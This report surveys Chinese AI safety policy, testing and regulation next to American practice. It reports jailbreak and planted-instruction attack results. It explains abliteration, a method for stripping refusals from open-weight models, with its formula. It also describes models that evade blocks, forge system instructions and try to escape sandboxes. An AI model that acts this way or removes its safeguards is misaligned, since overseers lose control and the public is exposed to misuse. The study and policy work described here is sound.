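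Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy sets the danger threshold at 50 percent on a test of virology lab skills, and requires any model above it to have filters that stop 99 percent of professional testers' attempts to get dangerous advice. A model that scores 60 percent with filters that stop 95 percent could not yet be released. Because the company chose both numbers before it had a product to sell, outsiders can see if it later changes them.

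Twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published such policies by December 2025, when METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea.

Western practice is itself a modest standard, and a Chinese developer could copy a typical American policy while committing itself to very little. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many policies said only that the company "may consider" a pause. Several measured risk relative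 to competitors, so one company's lower standards could excuse another's.

### A Chinese framework beside OpenAI's

The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also trains models, wrote with Concordia AI and released in July 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe it as an example for developers to adopt. They mention no comparable policy from a Chinese company, although they want Beijing to make such policies compulsory and so had reason to look for one.

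OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, makes a convenient comparison because it also has two levels of threshold.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Yellow line: stronger safeguards and controlled release | High: sufficient safeguards before release |
| Upper threshold | Red line: suspend development, release or both | Critical: sufficient safeguards during development as well |
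| Biological weapons | Red line if the model lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents | High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats; Critical if it helps experts create a highly dangerous new one |
| Cyberattack | Yellow and red lines | High if it automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided |
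| AI that does AI research | Covered, as "uncontrolled" research by AI | High if it matches a capable research engineer; Critical if it fully automates the work |
| Deception and self-replication | Covered | Subjects for research, with no thresholds |
| Persuasion | Covered | Dropped in April 2025 |
| Collusion between models | Covered | No threshold |

The Chinese framework took its basic structure, in which test results trigger safeguards fixed in advance, from policies that American companies had been publishing since 2023. It also borrowed tests. For biology it recommends WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge from a group led by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and LAB-Bench, from the American research organisation FutureHouse. The shared questions are evidence of American influence, because two teams working independently could both decide to measure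 biological risk but would not write the same questions.

The Chinese framework changes substance as well as labels. It follows what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph with one on each axis. It also covers more ways AI might escape human control. Its biological red line, read literally, is close to OpenAI's High threshold rather than its Critical one. A model that helps novices obtain a known pathogen could cross the line at which a developer following the Chinese framework would consider stopping, while OpenAI could release the same model with strong safeguards. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with such safeguards in July 2025, treating it as High in biology as a precaution.

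Unlike OpenAI's document, which describes what OpenAI will do, the Chinese framework describes what developers in general should do. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used it mainly to test other organisations' models. In the first round, in July 2025, no model crossed a red line, but some were in the yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, added ways to reduce the risks. American research has clearly influenced how Chinese experts measure severe risks, but the framework does not oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to do anything.

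### The promises of 2024 and 2025

Z.ai promised to publish a policy on severe risks when it signed the Seoul summit's commitments in May 2024. The commitments required each company to set thresholds for these risks, explain how it would stay below them, and publish both the thresholds and the explanation before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. MiniMax and 01.AI, two other Chinese startups, joined later.

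AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had kept these promises by the second half of 2025, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed were on METR's list. The missing companies included IBM and the French developer Mistral.

The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 are easier to keep. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed them through the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to assess a model's safety before release, to keep testing it afterwards, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave), and to fix weaknesses promptly. The commitments do not name a level of danger at which a company must stop. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse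 of AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to weapons. Five more companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for evidence of safety testing in 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control.

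These figures show that an outsider can seldom check whether a Chinese company has kept its promise. They do not show that the companies broke their word, because they promised to test their models but did not promise to publish the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish long safety reports for major models, but a count of everything American companies have released would probably include many small models without one.

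### Tests of what the models will do

Most of what outsiders know about safeguards in Chinese models comes from tests by third parties. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a wording designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

Nine months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did considerably better in CAISI's tests, although it would write exploits. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on malicious cyber requests, and even the most effective tended to make the model's answers less detailed. It also tried 31 public attacks that planted hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents the model had to read, and none succeeded. Automated attacks designed for each model took longer to work on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models,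 but not as long as on closed American ones. DeepSeek and Z.ai are separate companies, so these results are not evidence that DeepSeek improved.

CAISI's test design favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with the filters that their customers get, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. This is the right comparison for assessing the risk from a criminal who can download the weights, but it is a poor measure of how carefully Z.ai runs its own product.

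A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether the model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best American models. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

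K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure the models' full ability, so the results can't be used to compare safeguards. The network had no active defenders, so the results are an imperfect guide to real attacks.

The American government both tests Chinese models and competes with China, and politics can affect when it publishes its results. According to a former State Department official's article in Just Security, *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do.

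CAICT has a different conflict of interest, since its parent ministry promotes the industry that CAICT tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT rated two of the 15 coding models it tested in 2025 high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. It mostly withheld the models' names, so customers could not avoid the worst ones, and it tested no American models alongside them. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register and offered certificates.

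### Chinese tests of American models

Two Chinese organisations have compared Chinese and American models, and both rated Anthropic's Claude models among the safest. They seem to have little patriotic reason to favour an American company's models.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city government, tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, with and without five jailbreaking methods. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked the Claude models safest, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent under attack. A version of V3.2 that DeepSeek had tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version. DeepSeek's good result is hard to reconcile with CAISI's 94 percent, but the Beijing researchers tested a later model and included many everyday harms, which nearly all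 the models handled well.

Concordia AI continuously monitors AI models for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its risk index combines a model's capabilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a more capable model can score higher even if it refuses as often as before. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded rose by 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The index stayed low in all four fields for OpenAI's GPT models and Claude. For models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, it peaked early and then fell, at least for cyberattack.

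In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may reflect new tests, because Concordia had launched a second version of its monitor in July. Concordia also has an interest in drawing attention to severe risks because its business is addressing them.

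The split that Concordia found in May is roughly what commercial incentives would produce. Business customers like a model that refuses to help criminals, but few pay for protection against loss of control. Chinese developers also have fewer measures against loss of control to copy. Stelling and colleagues found that the Western policies offered hardly any worked-out ones and mostly described plans for research.

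### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, grades companies instead of models. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI each got a D, and Alibaba a D−. Since Meta and xAI are American, the large gap was between the top three companies and the rest rather than between the United States and China.

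For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mainly on public documents, and also on a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would therefore do badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the whole industry did worst on preventing loss of control.

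### Z.ai delays a model's weights

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to test and strengthen its controls in that time. Axios reported the delay in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the two weeks for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

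Foreign work probably shaped the form of this release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already restricted their best hacking models to organisations that register. Both tests come from American universities, and CAISI had used ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 five weeks earlier and noted in its report that Z.ai had published no cyber results of its own. Z.ai may have been answering that criticism, or it may simply have chosen a popular test on which it expected to do well.

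China regulates how companies disclose vulnerabilities, which explains a later change at Z.ai. The company had kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already known. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. No known rule, however, required the two-week delay.

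Z.ai also lost little by delaying, because it gives the weights away and announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises it. Both foreign practice and commercial interest favoured a delay, so it is impossible to say which was decisive. Z.ai's restriction expired after a fortnight, whereas the American companies' restrictions have no end date. Defenders therefore had a short head start in repairing their systems before attackers could get the same model.

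### Kimi, ByteDance and DeepSeek

By late October 2026 Moonshot had also introduced limits on Kimi's help with cyber offence, according to Concordia AI. Three months earlier, the British and American testers had publicly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work. The timing is consistent with influence from foreign testing, but other events in those months could also explain the limits. American agencies had accused Moonshot of copying, Z.ai had made its own cyber risks public, and Beijing had proposed export controls partly to prevent misuse. Moonshot also sells to businesses abroad that might not want a hacking tool on their networks. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which of these reasons mattered most. Any limits on Moonshot's own service would not affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

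ByteDance's new safety department is the hardest case to interpret. American developers had such departments first, but a large Chinese company would also want one to deal with regulators and, in ByteDance's case, to protect a very large number of users. There is no public evidence yet that the department has delayed or changed a model.

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking has a clear commercial motive. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the intended task. In a 2016 example, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled in a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race. DeepSeek reported that one of its models, barred from looking up answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, reached the site by another route. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down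 internal systems. A company has to fix this to get a useful product, because a model that looks up the answers in training does not learn to write the code itself.

American research gave Chinese engineers a name for this problem and some early examples, but they would have encountered it anyway. Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Alibaba have all described versions of it. In September an Alibaba team compared how often models tried to leave a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, to find answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried more often than any other model in the comparison, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, and its team did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

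Chinese companies have not disclosed anything as serious as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, but Colville points out that this is weak reassurance. In China, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and even in the American case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did.

### What open weights do to safeguards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce its filters, watch for misuse, ban users or correct mistakes in copies that other people hold. The model's own training to refuse remains, but it can be removed with a method called abliteration, which is cheaper than the kind of retraining that Perplexity gave R1.

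It relies on a discovery that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, after testing 13 open models that included Alibaba's Qwen. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, *d*, scaled to length 1, that largely controls whether the model refuses. They could then remove that direction from every internal vector *h*:

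*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

In a two-number example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), then *h* · *d* is 3 and *h*′ is (0, 4). This removes the part of the vector that signals "refuse" and leaves the rest unchanged. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. An engineer can also build the change permanently into the weights. The edited models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their other ability, so CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse them.

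Researchers in both countries are looking for safeguards that survive such tampering. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists Chinese papers on defending models against malicious fine-tuning and on making them unlearn harmful data. Results so far are discouraging. In late 2024, a group led from Princeton broke two earlier defences, sometimes just by changing details of the attacker's training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is more dependable, but it also removes knowledge that biologists and security engineers need.

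Open weights have benefits that Chinese officials and companies take seriously. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that they put Chinese technology into products around the world and make China look generous while American companies keep even their older models closed. It infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. Open weights also help defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents.

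Some of the disagreement inside China is about money. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to Moonshot technicians, their research team preferred open models because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. If the marketing team gets its way, Moonshot will keep control of its safeguards for commercial reasons, not for safety.

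Chinese experts increasingly treat open release as a risk to manage, though few call for ending it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, calls for joint arrangements to detect problems in open models and trace who is responsible. It describes catastrophic risks as poorly understood and ranks misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing. For harms that might be widespread and hard to reverse, it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to roll a system back or shut it down.

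Zeng Yi, who co-led that report and runs the Beijing institute, went further in September in a newspaper for Communist Party officials. He argued that nobody should deploy AI more intelligent than people until scientists have confirmed that they can control it. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said his company aims to build such AI. Z.ai publishes the weights of its best models, so it cannot roll back or shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

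## How foreign ideas enter a rival state's rules

Z.ai would have to act on Zeng Yi's warning only if officials turned it into a rule. Foreign researchers have published similar warnings for years, and a Chinese regulation could apply their ideas to every company in the country at once. Much of what outsiders know about how such regulations are made comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, who has traced the origins of several.

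### From a translated article to a regulation

Chinese party leaders seldom write AI rules themselves. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Xi Jinping as setting the direction and acting as a final check, while mid-level officials, professors, journalists and company policy staff supply most of the content. A foreign idea needs help from several of these people, and someone can drop it at any stage.

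| Stage | What happens to the idea | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and commentary | Chinese writers summarise and discuss it | Editors, cautious authors, censors |
| Advice | Professors, think tanks and companies bring it to officials | The official who picks the advisers; advisers who disagree |
| Expert draft | Advisers and officials write it into a draft | The internet regulator; other ministries during review |
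| Technical standard | A committee turns it into tests or limits | Companies and state institutes on the committee |
| Regulation | Ministries issue a binding text | The regulator, the party's Central Committee or Xi; for a national law, also the State Council and the legislature |

Commentary can be very quick. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) discussed that report in the month it came out, and *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) appeared ten days after the framework. Both papers came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a Chinese report on terrorists' and criminals' use of AI, a month after discussing the subject with the Brookings Institution in Munich.

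The Cyberspace Administration depends on advisers because it knows much less about AI than about controlling online content. When its officials met ByteDance staff to discuss algorithms, the staff had to use metaphors to explain them. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) says officials may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. The draft then goes to the agency's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public, and to the ministries again. Ministries can add provisions as well as block them. The market regulator, for example, probably added the ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

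Companies also have a say through standards committees. TC260's draft guide to the safe use of AI (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group among its drafters, along with banks and state institutes. A standard can also come before the regulation it seems to implement. In 2020, an industry alliance was already certifying news recommendation systems against requirements that foreshadowed the 2021 rules.

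National legislation is the highest stage and the slowest. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law. Concordia AI notes that in 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only more research on the subject.

### New York's directory and China's registry

The 2021 rules created a registry in which companies must file details of algorithms that could sway public opinion. When officials consulted experts on the draft, one pointed them to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies. The registry and the directory both publish a short description of what each algorithm does and sometimes of its data.

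Other evidence suggests that China might well have created a registry without New York's example. A Chinese law professor, Liu Deliang, had called for one in 2016 after a scandal over medical advertisements on the search engine Baidu. Chinese authorities already kept registers of everything from websites to building projects, and in 2019 the internet regulator set one up for blockchains. The American example may have strengthened an existing proposal. Chinese officials also changed the purpose of the registry. New York's directory shows citizens how their government uses algorithms, whereas the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives the public. By 2023 registration had moved beyond disclosure and become close to a licence, because officials withheld it until they thought a chatbot was safe enough.

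Companies also bring in foreign ideas and choose how to present them. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published a report summarising American and European proposals on deepfakes. The institute urged Beijing not to overreact and recommended the neutral term "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in state media. The regulator used the term in its draft rules of January 2022. It also adopted Tencent's broad definition, which covered computer-generated text and much else that officials had not been worried about, so Tencent may have persuaded the government to regulate more.

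These cases date from 2020 to 2022, and experts may have less influence now. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that officials have become much more cautious about binding rules and that lively academic debates seem to have little effect on policy.

### Western essays in Chinese media

Anyone in China with an internet connection can now read about the risk of losing control of AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (May 2026) examined how mainland media covered four essays that predict superhuman AI within a few years.

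- *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American AI project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines an American-Chinese race.
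- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, reviews the dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

The study's author, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, collected 61 main sources: six on *Superintelligence Strategy*, 13 on *Situational Awareness* and more than 20 on each of the others. The author does not explain how these sources were found or chosen. This matters for the main finding, that 85 percent of them (about 52) were neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay. A search for summaries would turn up mostly neutral articles, because people who find an essay ridiculous seldom summarise it at length. The author also describes the coverage as sympathetic, which is a stronger claim than this figure supports.

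Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay, which describes the Communist Party as a threat. The financial site Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. A recruitment firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers, published a shortened timeline of *AI 2027* that omitted China. Readers of the shortened versions got the warnings about AI without the argument that America must win. The study attributes most of the cuts to cautious editors rather than state orders, because the original essays are freely available in China and some articles did discuss the rivalry.

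Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay probably passed a million views each. These figures are good evidence of awareness, but a view may mean only that someone glanced at a headline. Nobody has shown that an official drafted a clause differently, or that an engineer changed a test, after reading one of these articles. State-affiliated bodies took little part in the coverage. One state outlet covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The study relies on Sheehan's research for the claim that such reading can influence policy, and his documented cases involve experts whom officials had chosen to consult.

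### Loss of control in official texts

Chinese officials have asked for controllable AI since at least 2018. The table traces the idea through eight texts that Sheehan, Concordia AI, Geopolitechs and others have described.

| Date | Text | What it contains on control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Speech by Xi | AI must be safe, reliable and controllable | Political direction |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee | People should always control AI | Guidance |
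| September 2024 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | AI might one day escape human control | Technical guidance |
| January 2025 | TC260's draft plan for standards | Future standards on loss of control | Draft |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | AI safety among the risks to monitor | Instructions to government bodies |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | Political direction |
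| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Human control at critical stages, with ways to shut a system down | Technical guidance |
| July 2026 | Speech by Xi | Measures to "forestall loss of control" | Political direction |

Xi's demand for control came before both the alarm that followed ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit of November 2023, so neither can have caused it. Foreign research may still have supplied a more exact idea of how control could fail. Framework 1.0 describes a future AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize power from people. In March 2023 OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had described outside testers checking whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. A year later Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. Two groups working separately would be unlikely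 to choose the same combination, so this is the best sign of borrowing in any of the official texts. The Chinese drafters apparently added self-awareness, which the American tests did not cover.

Framework 2.0 turned the warning into advice for engineers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and that a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. The framework also contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models and advises developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. The European Union's AI Act had already required a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems. But factory machines have had emergency stops for generations, so the resemblance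 is weak evidence that China copied Europe.

Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 partly repeated the party's own language. His call for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the English text quoted by MIRI, closely follows the official summary of the Politburo's session fifteen months earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by an international group of researchers in the same month as the speech, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. The term "loss of control" was so common by then that its use in both the speech and the paper is not evidence of who influenced whom.

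None of the eight texts binds companies. China Daily (2024) reported that TC260 described Framework 1.0 as technical guidance. The emergency plan assigns tasks to government departments and lists AI alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding, but on AI safety it only requires the state to strengthen risk monitoring and supervision.

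The guidance can still lead to binding requirements. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published its plan for 24 existing and future standards, and by October 2025 the ones on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. For this reason, Sheehan and Singer think the framework is addressed mainly to Chinese institutions. However, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a report in a state newspaper, links the framework to Beijing's diplomatic initiative on AI. Labelling came first, and it also serves the government's long-standing aim of controlling information. The draft plan proposed a guide to guardrails against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone had started writing the guide.

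### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, the forerunners of today's UK AISI and CAISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe what followed in China. Chinese scientists on a panel at a Beijing conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some put up websites claiming the title.

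The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its eight founding members included Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it internationally. Because it was a coalition, the government did not have to choose among the competing groups.

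CnAISDA's founding document mentions evaluation, research and standards, much the same functions as the British institute announced in 2023. But by October 2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and employs over a hundred people. Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and that it also gives the Chinese government some advice.

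AI Frontiers describes CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Many observers had expected it to supervise AI safety, because the Communist Party's leadership had called for a system to do so in July 2024 and a Chinese safety institute seemed the obvious body to run it.

Those who disagree point to the work of CnAISDA's members. CAICT, a state institute, tests models, and it asked the 17 companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It referred them to the policies of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as examples of good practice. A reader of AI Frontiers' article replied that DeepSeek and others had published accounts of their measures by July 2025. At CnAISDA's meeting in Shanghai that month, CAICT announced further disclosure and testing with the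 signatories, according to the technology news site IT Home (2025). This is mild supervision, since companies volunteer for it and CAICT has no power to stop a release. CnAISDA itself does less, so the evidence favours those who see it as a representative.

It may not keep that role either. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace it as China's voice on AI safety. Governments signed that organisation's founding agreement in July 2026, and it is headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese industry digest 网信产业动态周报 (2026).

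### Acharya's account of localisation

CnAISDA has the name and declared purposes of a Western institute but a different structure. Its name also changes with the audience, putting safety before development in English and after it in Chinese. Amitav Acharya, a political scientist at American University, described this kind of borrowing in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) and called it localisation. Local actors take a foreign norm, attach it to something their society already believes, and remove the parts that do not fit.

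Acharya's evidence came from South-East Asia. In the 1990s governments there adopted a European idea of security through regular consultation between possible enemies, because it resembled the informal diplomacy they already practised, but they left out its formal and intrusive procedures. They rejected humanitarian intervention, which contradicted their firm rule against interfering in each other's affairs. He expected localisation to work best when the new norm strengthens existing institutions and when respected local people argue for it.

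Warnings about loss of control meet these conditions well. The Communist Party already insists on controlling technology, so it can accept a warning about uncontrollable machines without changing its beliefs, and Yao and Fu have the necessary standing. The editors who cut the party from Amodei's essay removed the part that did not fit those beliefs. By the same reasoning, Beijing would be far less likely to accept independent inspectors who could publish criticism of a state project.

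The theory is almost too flexible, because nearly any outcome between complete adoption and complete refusal can be called localisation after the fact. A case in which the government went on to pass a law is a harder test.

### Gene editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier an international summit in Washington, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped to organise, had declared such births irresponsible until scientists knew much more about the risks. He had trained at Rice and Stanford universities and knew the debate, but he went ahead despite the international norm.

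China's own health ministry guidelines had also forbidden genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction since 2003, but they carried weak penalties. More than 120 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment on the day the news broke, and Chinese bioethicists then pressed for stronger regulation. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because no law specifically covered what he had done. A year later the legislature made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

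Acharya's conditions were met, since the foreign norm matched an existing Chinese one and respected Chinese scientists argued for it. But China did little to reshape the norm, and its ban resembles those in many other countries. The scandal and the old guidelines could probably have produced the law without the international debate. That debate had, however, given Chinese scientists an agreed standard for condemning He Jiankui within hours, and it had made the affair a national embarrassment, which may have brought the law forward.

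The consequences extended to AI in March 2022, when the party and the State Council issued instructions on the ethics of science that named AI, medicine and the life sciences as areas of particular concern. The rules on ethics committees that now cover sensitive AI research followed in 2023. A biologist's misconduct therefore probably did more than any foreign essay about AI to bring ethics review into Chinese AI laboratories.

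However, China gave up little by banning edited babies, because no Chinese industry earned money from them and no ministry thought national strength depended on them. A rule that delayed the release of a leading AI model would have powerful opponents, and no AI accident in China has yet caused comparable outrage.

### Agents of foreign influence

Acharya also expected local advocates to lose credibility if their audience saw them as serving outsiders. A foreign campaign for AI safety in China could therefore hurt the Chinese advocates it was meant to help. A general or a rival company could point to the foreign money, quote an American essay about defeating China, and question whose interests the advocates serve.

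Chinese scientists have been accused of serving foreign interests before. In 2008 a team led from an American university fed genetically modified rice to children in Hunan without properly telling their parents what it was. Greenpeace exposed the study in 2012, and the authorities punished three Chinese researchers. The next year a Chinese major general suggested in a state newspaper that genetically modified food might be a Western trap. The government was funding research on such crops, but the scientists were still accused of working for American interests. Labour activists fared worse. In December 2015 police detained several in Guangdong, and state media emphasised their foreign funding.

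American advocates face similar suspicion, even when their foreign ties are to an ally. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British institute that later supported the study of Chinese media, should have registered as a foreign agent.

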